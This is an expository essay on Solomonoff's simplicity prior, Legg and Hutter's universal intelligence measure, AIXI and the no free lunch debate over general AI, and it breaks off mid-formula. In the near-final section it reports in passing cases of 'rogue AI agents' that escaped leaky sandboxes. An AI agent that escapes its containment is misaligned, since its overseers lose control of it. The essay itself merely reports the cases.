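A measure of intelligence can include every computable task and still rank systems if a task's weight halves with each extra bit in the program that defines it. Ray Solomonoff proposed this kind of weighting for prediction in 1964, and Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter later based a definition of machine intelligence on it.

### The simplicity prior

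If a computer that can run any program takes its program from fair coin tosses, it runs a particular program of ℓ bits with probability 2^(−ℓ). It is therefore far more likely to produce outputs that have short programs. The *simplicity prior* weights each output by the total probability of all the programs that print it. No program may be the beginning of another, which ensures that the weights add up to at most 1.

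With 1,024 kinds of oatmeal, a 200-bit program for "tasty exactly when hot" gives that labelling about 2^824, or 10^248, times the weight of a typical patternless one. A simpler definition weights each output by 2^(−K), where K is its Kolmogorov complexity. Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter (2016) explain in *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* that the two definitions agree up to a constant factor. They argue that if some unknown program generated the task, spreading the weight evenly over programs is more natural than spreading it evenly over functions. This weighting is therefore also uniform, but over the bits of a program, and it depends on the programming language.

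### Universal intelligence

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) define an agent's intelligence as its ability to achieve goals in many different environments. An agent is any rule that chooses an action given everything that has happened so far. An environment is any rule that gives the probabilities of the next observation and the next reward. In one of their examples, the agent repeatedly guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show. If a right guess in round k earns 2^(−k), the total reward can't exceed 1. With fair coins, the expected total reward is 1/2 for an agent that always guesses "one" and 1/4 for an agent that always guesses "two".

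The *universal intelligence* of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ_{μ ∈ E} 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ).

- E is the set of all environments μ that a computer can simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. They may involve chance, as long as a computer can calculate the probabilities.
- K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program for μ on some fixed computer, the *reference machine*.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that π can expect in μ.

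Equal weights are impossible here because there are infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter chose the weight 2^(−K) to reward agents for using Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. They point out that intelligence tests do the same. For example, the expected continuation of 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although a polynomial also fits all four numbers and continues with 58.

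They show that the measure ranks some simple agents sensibly. An agent that records which action has brought the best reward after each observation beats one that acts at random. It also beats the chess computer Deep Blue, which is useless in nearly every environment except chess, and chess takes a fairly long program to describe. An agent that plans two steps ahead does better still. In one environment, the agent can rest at the bottom of a playground slide for a tiny reward, or climb for no reward and then slide down for a much larger one. Climbing and sliding brings more than five times the reward of resting twice, but an agent that considers only the next reward will choose to rest.

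*AIXI*, an ideal agent that Hutter defined in 2000, achieves the highest possible score. It starts with the simplicity prior over environments, updates the weights after each observation, and takes the action with the highest expected future reward.

Some critics objected that the no free lunch theorems make universal intelligence impossible. Legg and Hutter reply that the theorems don't apply because the weighting is not uniform. The weighting also fails the weaker condition under which all search algorithms tie on average, which is that functions that are shuffles of one another get equal weight. Almost every shuffle of "tasty exactly when hot" needs a much longer program, so it gets less weight.

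### What a change of language does

Suppose there are only three environments, with the codes 0, 10 and 110, which give them weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Agent A earns the full reward in the first and nothing in the others, while agent B does the reverse. A second reference machine swaps the codes of the first and third environments.

| Environment | Reward of A | Reward of B | Weight | Weight after the swap |
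|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/8 |
| Second | 0 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Third | 0 | 1 | 1/8 | 1/2 |
| **Score of A** | | | **0.5** | **0.125** |
| **Score of B** | | | **0.375** | **0.75** |

A leads on the first machine and B on the second, although neither agent has changed.

The usual defence of Kolmogorov complexity, that the choice of language hardly matters, does not hold for Υ. A translator program of fixed length can run one machine's programs on another, so complexities differ by at most that length. This is enough for Solomonoff's method of prediction, where changing the language adds at most a constant number of mistakes on an endless sequence. But a difference of c bits multiplies an environment's weight in Υ by up to 2^c, and Υ averages over environments before any data have come in, so nothing later corrects the weights.

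*Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2008) shows how extreme the effect can be. For any environment, one can build a machine that runs it when given the one-bit program 1. Programs that begin with one to 20 zeros followed by a 1 never finish. Programs for all other environments begin with 21 zeros, followed by their usual code. The chosen environment then has a weight of 1/2, and all the others together weigh less than a millionth. If the chosen environment is chess against an opponent that Deep Blue nearly always beats, Deep Blue gets close to the highest possible score.

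Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that the reference machine can also make AIXI behave badly. For any computable policy, such as "do nothing", there is an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but gives no reward after the first departure from it. Some reference machine gives this environment about 99% of the total weight. Any departure then has an expected reward of less than 0.01, so AIXI follows the policy for as long as it expects the policy to yield more than that. It never discovers its mistake, because this environment is indistinguishable from the normal ones until the agent departs from the policy. Leike and Hutter call this weighting a *dogmatic prior*.

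AIXI with one reference machine can therefore score arbitrarily close to the minimum on a measure that uses another. Conversely, any computable policy, including one that does nothing, can score arbitrarily close to the maximum under some choice of reference machine. Hutter, who co-invented the measure, concludes with Leike that it is "entirely subjective".

We also can't avoid choosing weights by looking for an agent that does at least as well as another in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter prove that no such agent exists. If two agents ever choose differently in the same situation, some computable environment leads to that situation and then gives the first agent a reward of 1 at every step and the second agent no reward.

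### Replies and repairs

Legg and Hutter had already acknowledged in 2007 that the ranking of agents can depend on the reference machine. They suggested allowing only simple machines, and expected that switching between these would make little difference to the scores of highly capable agents. Their expectation is plausible for machines that nobody has designed to produce a particular result, but their suggestion needs a definition of "simple" that doesn't itself depend on a machine. Markus Müller tried to find one by imagining a process that moves randomly from machine to machine, where a move is more likely if the translator it requires is short. He looked for the machines on which this process would settle, but found that it doesn't settle.

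Another proposal is to require short translators in both directions between the chosen machine and some standard one. Leike and Hutter object that this only moves the choice to the standard machine. Their calculations suggest that the requirement would also be a weak safeguard. A dogmatic machine with a threshold of 1% can run the standard machine's programs with only seven extra bits. The translator in the other direction must contain a description of the policy, so a limit on its length would exclude complicated dogmas before it excluded "do nothing".

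AIXI's behaviour is easier to repair than the measure, because the underlying problem is that AIXI explores too little to correct its prior. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling as a remedy. The agent picks an environment at random according to its current weights and acts for a while as if that environment were the true one. Tor Lattimore designed an agent whose average performance approaches the best possible from its current situation, whatever the reference machine. But Leike and Hutter point out that this agent must take actions that, by its own estimates, are probably very harmful or dangerous. The agent can also meet the guarantee by falling into a trap, because even the best action available there earns almost nothing.

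Ebtekar and colleagues concede that, with a suitable code, any weighting can count as a preference for simplicity. They propose to fix this by measuring simplicity relative to the information a predictor already has. This is reasonable for prediction, but if it were used to rank agents, two people with different information could arrive at different rankings.

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses judging intelligence by decisions in many environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The example of 2, 4, 6, 8 only partly supports Legg and Hutter. It shows that people consider it intelligent to use Occam's razor, which is relevant to a definition, but it does not show that the razor gives each environment the right weight.

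### Hibbard's finite version

Hibbard wanted a measure that a few short programs couldn't dominate. He replaced programs with machines that have a fixed number of internal states. Each machine's current state and the agent's action determine the next state, the observation and the reward. He gave all machines of the same size equal weight. He found that if no machine ever returns to an earlier state, every agent gets the same score.

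The proof is another pairing argument. Suppose rewards are 0 or 1, and each machine is paired with one that differs only in the reward for one action in one state. Until the agent takes that action in that state, it sees the same things in both machines, so it takes the action in both or in neither. If it takes the action, it earns 1 in one machine and 0 in the other. States never repeat, so the agent can't use what it learned, and its average reward at every step is 1/2. If states could repeat, an agent could remember which action had earned a reward and take it again.

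Hibbard thinks the condition holds for the physical universe, because the second law of thermodynamics prevents it from returning exactly to an earlier state. People still learn because new situations resemble old ones. He therefore proposes writing the environments in an ordinary programming language with numerical variables, so that similar actions usually have similar results, and setting a minimum and a maximum program length. The minimum prevents a few very short programs from determining the score. The maximum makes the number of environments finite, so longer programs can have as much weight as shorter ones, or more. Hibbard sees reason to weight them this way because an environment is a question for the agent rather than an answer, and longer programs tend to be harder questions. His version still depends on the choice of language and length limits, but he makes these choices openly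 and aims for environments that resemble the real world.

### How large the free lunch is

Even with an agreed reference machine, the simplicity prior gives only a small advantage. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, consider a person who has tasted all but a fixed number of the possible kinds of oatmeal. In a result they call "extremely weak", they prove that if the kinds are described by enough features, some learner has an expected error below 1/2 on the remaining kinds. The learner predicts "tasty" if every bowl so far was tasty, and otherwise gives a constant answer that is wrong at most half the time on average. The prior gives the labelling "always tasty" at least a fixed weight δ however many features there are, while the weight of the labellings that differ from it only on untasted kinds becomes negligible. The learner's expected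 error is therefore at most about (1 − δ)/2. If δ were 1%, this would be 49.5%, even after the person had tasted almost every kind.

Lattimore and Hutter get better results for simple tasks, using a learner that picks the simplest labelling consistent with the data. This learner still needs a good sample. Suppose there are four features, and oatmeal is tasty exactly when hot. Someone who tastes only the eight cold kinds will find them all bad, conclude that oatmeal is never tasty, and be wrong about all eight hot kinds. The chance that eight kinds picked at random would all be cold is only 1 in 12,870, and Lattimore and Hutter take this to justify choosing training data at random.

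For search, Everitt and colleagues prove that there is a free lunch under the simplicity prior when methods are scored by the number of evaluations they need to find the maximum. But they prove, under weak assumptions, that no computable method does much better than random search. For this score, the limit applies even to methods that no computer could run.

One reason for such limits is that the simplicity prior includes the uniform average. A short program can copy the coin tosses that follow it to its output. If the program is c bits long, at least 2^(−c) of the prior's total weight is uniform. No learner does better than chance on that share, so with two labels, every learner's expected error is at least 2^(−c)/2.

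In search, the functions with a single hidden maximum from the "almost no free lunch" theorem have a similar effect. If they share 2^(−20) of the weight equally and there are 60 yes/no features, every method needs at least about 550 billion tastings on average to find the best bowl. Random search might need a million times as many, so there is room to improve on it, but each additional feature doubles the minimum.

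### No cleverest predictor

Comparisons under the simplicity prior use each predictor's average performance. Hilary Putnam argued in the 1960s that even without averages, no computable predictor can be the best, because each one fails on some computable sequence. An opponent can produce that sequence by running the predictor's program and reversing each prediction. If the predictor uses Laplace's rule of succession and predicts "tasty" when the probability is exactly 1/2, the opponent alternates bad and good bowls.

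It is easy to build a better predictor, which predicts alternation until the first exception and then switches permanently to Laplace's rule. It eventually gets every prediction right on any sequence where Laplace's rule does, and also on the alternating sequence. But there is another sequence on which it always fails, and the same is true of every further improvement.

Belot (2020), in *Absolutely No Free Lunches!*, extends this to five kinds of prediction problem, with and without the requirement that predictors and sequences be computable. In every case he shows either that each learner has a rival that succeeds in strictly more situations, or that each learner has an "evil twin" that succeeds only where the learner fails. When success means predicting correctly from some point on, each learner has both. Putnam's construction produces the better rival, and reversing all of the learner's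 predictions produces the evil twin.

Some learners can dominate others even though Leike and Hutter proved that no agent dominates another, because their proof measures total reward, which counts early mistakes that eventual success ignores. Domination gives only a partial ranking, since a learner and its evil twin succeed on different sequences and neither dominates the other. Only a task weighting can turn this ranking into a single score.

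Belot also shows that failures are vastly more common than successes. Once a learner has made its last mistake, its own predictions determine the rest of the sequence. There is at most one success for each finite beginning up to that mistake, so the successes could be written in a numbered list, while the set of all sequences is too large for any list. If we require only that mistakes become rare, the successes are also too numerous for a list, but they are still scarce in another sense. Suppose two players take turns adding blocks of bits to a sequence. Whatever the first player does, the second can make the learner fail, for example by repeatedly adding enough wrongly predicted bits to bring the error rate above half. These comparisons do not use probabilities, so they cannot be used to estimate how often a learner will fail in practice. The simplicity prior gives positive weight to every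 computable sequence, including all of those on which a computable learner succeeds.

### Why no computer can run the ideal

Putnam's argument also shows why nobody can program Solomonoff's ideal predictor. The predictor makes only a finite number of mistakes on any computable sequence. If it were computable, the sequence that contradicts its every prediction would be computable too, and the predictor would make infinitely many mistakes on it, which is a contradiction. In practice, finding the shortest program for some data requires knowing which shorter programs will eventually print them, and no general method can tell which programs will run for ever. AIXI has the same problem, and Leike and Hutter proved in *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) that it is not computable either.

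In 2007, Legg and Hutter wondered whether another no free lunch theorem might limit the scores of computable agents. Leike and Hutter have since ruled out any limit below AIXI's score, at least when later rewards count for less. A computable agent can get arbitrarily close to that score by storing enough of AIXI's first actions in a table, whatever it does afterwards. If each reward counts for 5% less than the one before, 90 steps are enough to come within 0.01 of AIXI's score. But even with only two possible perceptions at each step, the table has about 10^27 entries, and no general method exists for working them out.

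Practical versions give up some generality. AIXItl limits the length and running time of the programs it searches, although *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes a reference machine on which it never acts. In 2011, Joel Veness and colleagues published a Monte Carlo approximation of AIXI that samples possible futures instead of evaluating all of them.

The measure also has to be approximated. Legg and Hutter suggest generating environment programs at random and averaging an agent's scores on them, and Legg and Veness developed a practical test in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011). A related test by José Hernández-Orallo, the C-test, asks for the next item in sequences such as a, d, g, j (the answer is m). It is computable because it replaces Kolmogorov complexity with a version that also counts running time. Each question has one answer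 much simpler than the alternatives, so the choice of reference machine matters less. But the C-test measures only prediction and leaves out environments in which an agent has to act.

People have taken the C-test, and Legg and Hutter consider the results intuitively reasonable, but nobody knows how a human would score on universal intelligence. Legg and Hutter suggest that humans might not score very high compared with some learning programs, because much of the human brain is specialised for handling information from the senses.

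## The argument that general intelligence is impossible

Some critics of the idea of superintelligent AI believe that the theorems settle the question. Their argument, in its simplest form, has two premises and two conclusions:

1. A general intelligence would have to do better than other methods on average over all possible tasks.
2. By the no free lunch theorems, no method does.
3. So there can be no general intelligence.
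4. So fears of one are misplaced.

AISafety.info, a website that introduces newcomers to AI risk, describes and rejects an argument of this kind. Premise 2 is true for the uniform average and the usual measures of performance. The weak points are premise 1 and the step from 3 to 4.

### From Kelly to Richards

The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017) made a related argument without much mathematics. He claimed that humans do not have general-purpose minds and that AIs won't either, because engineers can't optimise every dimension of a design at once. A single machine built for every purpose, he argued, would do each job worse than a specialised one. He pointed out that machines as a class outrun and outlift people, but no single machine beats an average person at everything.

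A few months later the neuroscientist Erik Hoel quoted Wolpert and Macready's theorem in *Superintelligence is a free lunch* (2017). He did not rely on their proof, because it ignores how likely each possibility is. Instead he proposed a looser "No Free Lunch principle" for evolution, engineering and intelligence. His main example is an organism fitter than every other in every environment. It would have to withstand more heat than the bacteria of deep-sea vents, survive harsher conditions than a tardigrade and hunt better than a pack of orcas. We can define such an organism, but it can't exist, and Hoel thinks the same is true of superintelligence.

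Without the proof, the principle needs evidence of its own, and the analogy supports only a weak version of it, that one system is unlikely to be *best* at everything. But humans have driven other species to extinction without being best at everything; tardigrades, for example, are hardier. A reader commenting below Hoel's essay adds that humans outperform lizards on a huge variety of problems, and that the speed of light doesn't prevent machines from being very fast by human standards.

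In an essay arguing that an intelligence explosion is impossible, François Chollet, who created the deep learning library Keras, wrote that we know "for a fact" from the no free lunch theorem that there is no general intelligence. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson responded that citing the theorem to claim anything useful about the limits of AI was "not a promising sign".

The neuroscientist and AI researcher Blake Richards gave a more careful version in a 2022 podcast interview, which Steven Byrnes quotes in *Response to Blake Richards*. Richards said that if AGI (artificial general intelligence) means a system that is good at literally anything, the theorem proves it impossible. But he added that the theorem covers all possible tasks, including bizarre ones, and that for the tasks people care about "we don't have a mathematical proof". He only suspected that no single system will ever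 fold proteins, manage traffic, manufacture new materials and also chat about your grandmother's latest visit. When a reader complained that people misapply the theorem, Byrnes replied in the post's comments that Richards had not made that mistake.

### Two replies

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who studies the risks of advanced AI at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, answered Chollet in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He argued that if the theorem ruled out general intelligence in any sense that matters, it would also rule out human intelligence. But the problem humans solve is general enough to get them to the Moon, unlike the problem an octopus solves. People would be helpless in a universe whose future had no simple relation to its past, but a system doesn't need to work in such a universe to have a large effect in ours.

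Yudkowsky also ranks rules for predicting coin tosses from less to more general. A rule that always gives heads a probability of 0.73 suits only coins with that bias. Laplace's rule of succession can learn any constant bias. A person can also notice a pattern such as HTTHTT, and Solomonoff's ideal predictor would eventually learn any pattern that a short program can generate.

We can quantify the first part of this ranking by measuring loss in bits, as for classifiers. The table shows the expected loss over 1,000 tosses.

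| Source of the tosses | Always 50% heads | Always 73% heads | Laplace's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 1,000 | 1,172 | 1,004 |
| Coin with 73% heads | 1,000 | 841 | 846 |
| Coin with 7% heads | 1,000 | 1,789 | 371 |
| HTT repeated | 1,000 | 1,410 | 924 |

The first row, for the fair coin, gives the uniform average. No rule does better there than always predicting 50%, but Laplace's rule loses only 4 bits more, whereas the specialised rule loses 172 more. On the coin that suits the specialised rule perfectly, Laplace's rule is only 5 bits behind. Yudkowsky remarks that the loss from using the more general rule is small, though not zero.

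His ranking depends on which environments the real world is likely to produce. He takes this task weighting from experience, so Hume's problem of induction applies to it. This seems harmless in a debate about AI, because people who dismiss the danger also rely on experience.

Chollet had also asked whether a human brain could learn to control the body of an octopus. Yudkowsky answers that the brain's motor cortex might resemble the fixed 73% rule, which never changes its estimate, or it might resemble Laplace's rule with 72 heads and 26 tails already counted. This rule also starts at 73%, but after 1,000 tosses of the 7% coin its estimate would fall to about 13%. Which comparison is more accurate is an empirical question that the theorem doesn't help to answer.

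Byrnes has a different reply to Richards. He changes "folding proteins" to "building a system that folds proteins", and does the same for the other tasks. He then imagines giving the mathematician John von Neumann the scientific literature, a computing cluster and 30 years for each project. Protein folding and directing traffic have little in common, but working out what sort of system would do each task and then building it takes similar skill. An AI with this skill wouldn't need to know how to fold proteins, because it could download AlphaFold, DeepMind's specialised program, or try to invent it.

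This doesn't get around the theorem, since an AI together with all the tools it builds is still a single learner, with the same uniform average as any other. But Byrnes doesn't need to get around it, because he uses "general" to mean the opposite of "specific", as in "in general, Boston has nice weather", and not "universal". He says in *The No Free Lunch theorem for dummies* that even an AI that produced brilliant papers in every field every few minutes would be compatible with the theorem. He doesn't prove that such an AI is feasible, and he says only "maybe" about von Neumann's chances. So Richards's suspicion could still be right, but it is a conjecture about engineering.

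### LeCun and Hassabis

The dispute became much more prominent in December 2025, when Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that there is "no such thing as general intelligence". According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he argued that people only seem general to themselves, and that they are bad at chess, for example, because they lack the memory to search many possible continuations. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* reports that he had earlier made a milder version of the point in Paris, calling the term AGI "kind of a misnomer".

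Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system must specialise to some degree in the kinds of task it learns from. But he said that a general system can in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, and that brains and today's large AI models are approximately such systems. As for chess, he thought it amazing that brains evolved for hunting and gathering had invented the game at all, along with science and the 747.

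Hassabis wasn't claiming that current models perform as well as people. In January 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that he considered them "nowhere near" human-level AGI. By May he thought AGI was possible within five years, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity in the foothills of the singularity*.

LeCun gave a further reason in February 2026. Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence* quotes him as saying that we think we're general because we can imagine only the problems we can understand. This is probably true to some extent, but people can describe many tasks they can't do. Chess players know that computers are better than they are, and people wrote the programs that beat them. The no free lunch theorems themselves are about tasks that no human could learn.

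Being bad at some tasks doesn't show that a system lacks general intelligence. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* makes this point about AI systems, which may be outstanding overall and still fail at things that look obvious to us. It also warns against inferring broad ability from an excellent result on one kind of task. Both points apply to humans and chess.

### Defining generality away

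In February 2026, LeCun and three colleagues turned his position into a paper, *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). It sets three requirements for a definition of the field's goal: the goal must be feasible, the definition must be internally consistent (a goal described as general must really be general), and there must be a clear way to measure progress.

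Goldfeder and colleagues say that all the existing definitions they consider fail. They argue that a definition covering everything computable isn't feasible, citing the no free lunch theorem, and that a definition covering less, such as everything humans can do, isn't consistent because it isn't truly general. Requiring both feasibility and consistency therefore rules out any use of the word "general", whatever the facts about AI. They anticipate the complaint that this is only semantics, and reply that semantics matter a great deal when a whole field is choosing its goal. That is a fair reason to prefer another word, but it isn't evidence about what anyone can build.

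Proponents of this argument take the theorem to mean that no single general-purpose algorithm works best for every problem. This is true, but it doesn't show that general intelligence is impossible. A system could come second to a different specialist on each task and still beat people at all of them.

People who argue that general intelligence is impossible are also too quick to call Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence infeasible. Universal intelligence measures an agent's performance across all computable environments, and they object that no finite system could have strong ability across so many. But the measure gives every agent a score, and an agent can score well while failing in nearly all environments, as long as those environments together have little weight.

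The proposed replacement is *Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, or SAI. An SAI can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to do useful tasks that humans can't. It is measured by how quickly it acquires new skills. This has the advantage of rewarding learning instead of stored knowledge, but which system is faster can depend on how much each task counts. Suppose system A needs 2 hours to learn bookkeeping and 10 to learn welding, while system B needs 5 and 4. If the tasks count equally, B is faster, with an average of 4.5 hours to A's 6. If bookkeeping counts three times as much as welding, A is faster, with an average of 4 hours to B's 4.75.

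Goldfeder and colleagues restrict the new tasks to those with "utility" to exclude the endless supply of useless ones. They leave utility undefined and say the choice of definition is largely irrelevant to their argument. But utility is how they weight tasks, and SAI can't rank systems without a weighting. If every possible task counted equally, the theorem would apply to learning speed too, and no system would adapt faster than another on average.

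### Specialists and finite energy

Goldfeder and colleagues also restate the theorem in terms of energy. A system that uses a finite amount of energy to learn a finite set of tasks should outperform one that spreads the same energy over infinitely many, because the second system's energy per task approaches zero.

This argument is different from the theorem, which doesn't involve energy. The theorem for learning holds even for a learner with unlimited computing power. It also doesn't favour specialists, who do no better than any other learner under the uniform average. A learner's successes on some tasks must be offset by failures on others, but as the count of patternless labellings showed, almost all of those failures can be on tasks that nobody wants done. So the theorem gives no reason to expect that a system that learns to fold laundry will get worse at predicting protein structures.

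The energy argument also needs two assumptions. The first is that the system divides its energy roughly equally among tasks. If the tasks had weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, a system could ignore all but the first ten and still cover 99.9% of the total weight. The second is that effort on one task doesn't help with another. But a child who learns long multiplication can work out infinitely many products, even though the energy spent on learning each one is zero in the argument's sense.

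How much tasks compete for resources, and how much they help each other, is therefore an empirical question. Goldfeder and colleagues give some evidence of competition. Training one network on several tasks can cause "negative transfer", in which the tasks make conflicting demands on the network's parameters and performance falls. AlphaFold's large gains in 2021 came from training and design choices aimed at a single scientific problem. LeCun and Manyika (2026) say that the protein models that work well are still very specialised, although they mention hopes for more generic ones. Hoel reports a study by Julian Togelius in which no game-playing program did well across a whole selection of computer games.

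There is also evidence against this argument, some of it from people who make it. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that training on several tasks can help when the tasks share structure. Goldblum and colleagues' combined image network did well on both small and large collections. Hoel later added a note to his essay acknowledging that individual agents can now do very well on multiple tasks without the switching between modules he had described. He now expects human-equivalent "general" AI in his lifetime, though he still thinks true superintelligence is impossible.

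Many large models send each query to a specialised subset of their parameters. Goldfeder and colleagues see this as an admission that uniform generality doesn't work, but the evidence is ambiguous. They may be right about the engineering, yet a single system can still do many things if it divides the work internally, just as Byrnes's AI doesn't become less general by downloading AlphaFold.

They also point out that planning problems quickly become intractable in the worst case, and that a specialist can avoid this by restricting the situations it handles. But a general system could often use the same restrictions once it recognised the kind of problem.

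*Orthogonality is expensive* frames the question more usefully as how much specific skill a system loses as it becomes more general. A single general system might prevail if the loss is small, but we should expect many specialists if it is large. The post traces this trade-off to the no free lunch theorems, but the theorems don't determine the size of the loss, which depends on real tasks and real machines. The evidence so far makes some loss likely, particularly at the very top of a narrow field, but doesn't show that it is large enough to keep a general system below human level.

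### Counting functions

Hassabis says that brains can in theory learn anything computable. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that even if brains are approximately universal computers, the space of possible functions is so vast that we can represent only an "infinitesimal fraction" of it.

The argument's arithmetic is correct. There are 2^(2^n) possible yes/no functions of an n-bit input. If B bits are enough to describe the complete state of a system, including everything it has learned, then the system has at most 2^B states and can compute at most 2^B of these functions. A generous guess is that a brain takes 10^15 bits to describe. If that is right, and oatmeal is described by 60 yes/no features, the brain could only ever represent fewer than one in N of the possible labellings, where N is a number with 300 quadrillion digits.

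But the same is true of every physical system. There are 2^324, or about 10^97, possible black-and-white pictures of 18 by 18 pixels. Even a computer that stored one bit on each of the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe could represent only an infinitesimal share of the ways to sort those pictures into two classes. The argument applies equally to a thermostat, a brain and the largest possible computer, so it can't show that humans are specialised in a way that some other system might not be.

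When systems differ in how many functions they can represent, this count ranks the wrong one higher. With 40 features there are about 1.1 trillion kinds of oatmeal, so a table with one bit for each kind takes up 137 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. We can fill in the table to represent any possible labelling, so it is perfectly general by this standard, but it can't predict whether an untasted bowl will be good. Intelligence depends on which functions a system can find from limited data, and whether those functions come up in practice.

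### What a universal computer can learn

Hassabis's own argument has a similar gap. A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a computer, with unlimited memory, and a universal one can run any program it is given. A learner is given only data and has to find the program itself. A new laptop, for example, is universal apart from its limited memory, but it hasn't learned anything.

More time, memory and data don't close the gap. A universal machine can compute any computable function if it is given the right program, but Putnam's argument rules out a computable predictor that can find the right program in every case, however long it runs. Byrnes notes that even Solomonoff's ideal predictor does worse than chance forever on some strings of bits. If Hassabis meant that a single system could learn every computable function from examples, his claim is false.

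A weaker version of the claim is true. People can learn a procedure from instructions, without inferring it from examples, and with pencil and paper they can carry out any program for as long as they have the patience. This is a kind of generality that a thermostat lacks. Kelly objects that the theory assumes infinite memory and time, while in practice a difference in speed can be a matter of life and death. He is right that universality doesn't determine how well a system will perform in the time available. But he goes too far in concluding that only a substrate like the brain's could produce equivalent thinking, because a computer made of something else might be fast enough.

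The invention of chess supports Hassabis's position better than Turing machines do. People can design aircraft, although natural selection never favored anyone for doing so, so the abilities it did favor must extend well beyond hunting and gathering. How far they extend is uncertain, but chess and aircraft are evidence about tasks that exist in the world, and neither counting functions nor universal computation can provide that.

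### Whether the conclusion would be reassuring

LeCun accepts that the argument applies to humans, which defends step 3 against Yudkowsky's first reply but makes step 4 much weaker. If human intelligence isn't general, a system doesn't need general intelligence to transform the world or endanger other species. By definition, an SAI could learn to outperform people at anything they do. LeCun says that machines will eventually surpass us "in all domains where humans are intelligent", in a passage that a commenter quotes under *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*.

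LeCun also has other reasons for his lack of concern about AI. In the podcast, he said that being intelligent doesn't make something want to dominate. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reports that he still held that view of extinction in October 2026. *‘I think he’s completely deluded’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he blamed recent cases of rogue AI agents on leaky sandboxes, the isolated environments meant to contain them. These claims are about what AI systems will try to do and how well developers can contain them, and whether they are right doesn't depend on whether anyone calls the systems general.

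## General intelligence over a stated range of tasks

We can still define general intelligence without covering all tasks, but we have to choose which tasks to include, how much each one counts, what resources a system may use, and whether the score measures skill or the speed of acquiring it. Any of these choices can change which of two systems scores higher. Suppose translator A gets 90% of French sentences right and 20% of Finnish ones, while translator B gets 60% of both. A is better on French alone. If we add Finnish with equal weight, B leads by 60% to 55%. If French counts three times as much as Finnish, A leads by 72.5% to 60%. If a time limit then cuts A's French score to 50% and leaves B's scores unchanged, B leads again. A might still score higher if we measured how quickly each system learns a new language, such as Hungarian.

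Legg and Hutter's definition of universal intelligence covers all computable environments and gives simpler ones more weight. It sets no limit on computing resources, because they consider such limits "either superfluous, or wrong" in a definition. Later definitions make different choices.

### Leaving the weights to the user

Shane Legg coined the term "artificial general intelligence" in 2001 for a book by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, according to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), though Mark Gubrud had used it earlier. Goertzel published his own definition in 2010 and restated it in *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021). The *pragmatic general intelligence* of an agent π is its expected performance when someone else supplies the probabilities of environments and goals:

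Σ_μ Σ_g ν(μ) γ(g, μ) V(π, μ, g).

Here ν(μ) is the weight of environment μ, γ(g, μ) is the weight of goal g in that environment, and V is how well the agent achieves the goal over a suitable period. The goals can depend on the environment. In a canteen, finding a tasty bowl of oatmeal quickly might have a weight of 0.9 and predicting the taste of every bowl a weight of 0.1, while in a food laboratory the weights might be reversed. An agent that scores 0.8 at finding and 0.4 at predicting then gets 0.76 in the canteen and 0.44 in the laboratory.

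Goertzel's formula is more of a template than a definition. If the weights favour simplicity and the goals are rewards, it is essentially universal intelligence. If every possible labelling gets equal weight, all learners tie on unseen cases. The formula makes it obvious that someone has to supply the weights, but it provides no way to choose them.

A second version, *efficient* pragmatic general intelligence, divides performance on each goal by the computing effort spent on it, so a fast, inaccurate program can outscore a slow, accurate one. For example, a program that always answers "tasty" might be right half the time after one step of computation, while a careful learner is right 95% of the time after 1,000 steps. The first program would score about 500 times higher. A fixed computing budget would avoid this problem, but someone would have to choose the budget.

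### Efficiency of learning

François Chollet, who had cited the no free lunch theorem against general intelligence, gave his own definition in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He still takes the theorem to show that learning requires assumptions, but concludes that general intelligence is a matter of degree, relative to a scope of tasks. He compares it to physical fitness. People who do well on one test of fitness tend to do well on others, but nobody is fit enough to function on the surface of Venus. The mind is similarly limited, since people are very good at finding the shortest route through a few points on a flat map but do worse at finding the longest than one of the simplest rules a computer could follow.

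Chollet's main complaint about existing tests is that developers can buy skill, either by building in knowledge or by supplying more practice. OpenAI Five, a program for the video game Dota 2, beat top players after 45,000 years' worth of play. Within days of its public release, players who weren't champions found strategies that reliably beat it. He therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill, given what it knew at the start and what it experienced. In slightly simplified notation, his formula is

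I = average over tasks T of [ω_T θ_T Σ_C Pr(C) × GD / (p + e)].

- ω_T is the value someone places on task T, and θ_T is the level of skill that counts as solving it.
- C is a course of training that brings the system to that level, and Pr(C) is its probability.
- p, for *priors*, is the share of the information in the shortest solution that the system had before training.
- e, for *experience*, is the relevant information that training supplied, on the same scale. Information that a slow learner fails to absorb counts again when training repeats it.
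- GD, for *generalisation difficulty*, is the share of the solution still missing for someone who has both the untrained system and the shortest program that performs perfectly in training.

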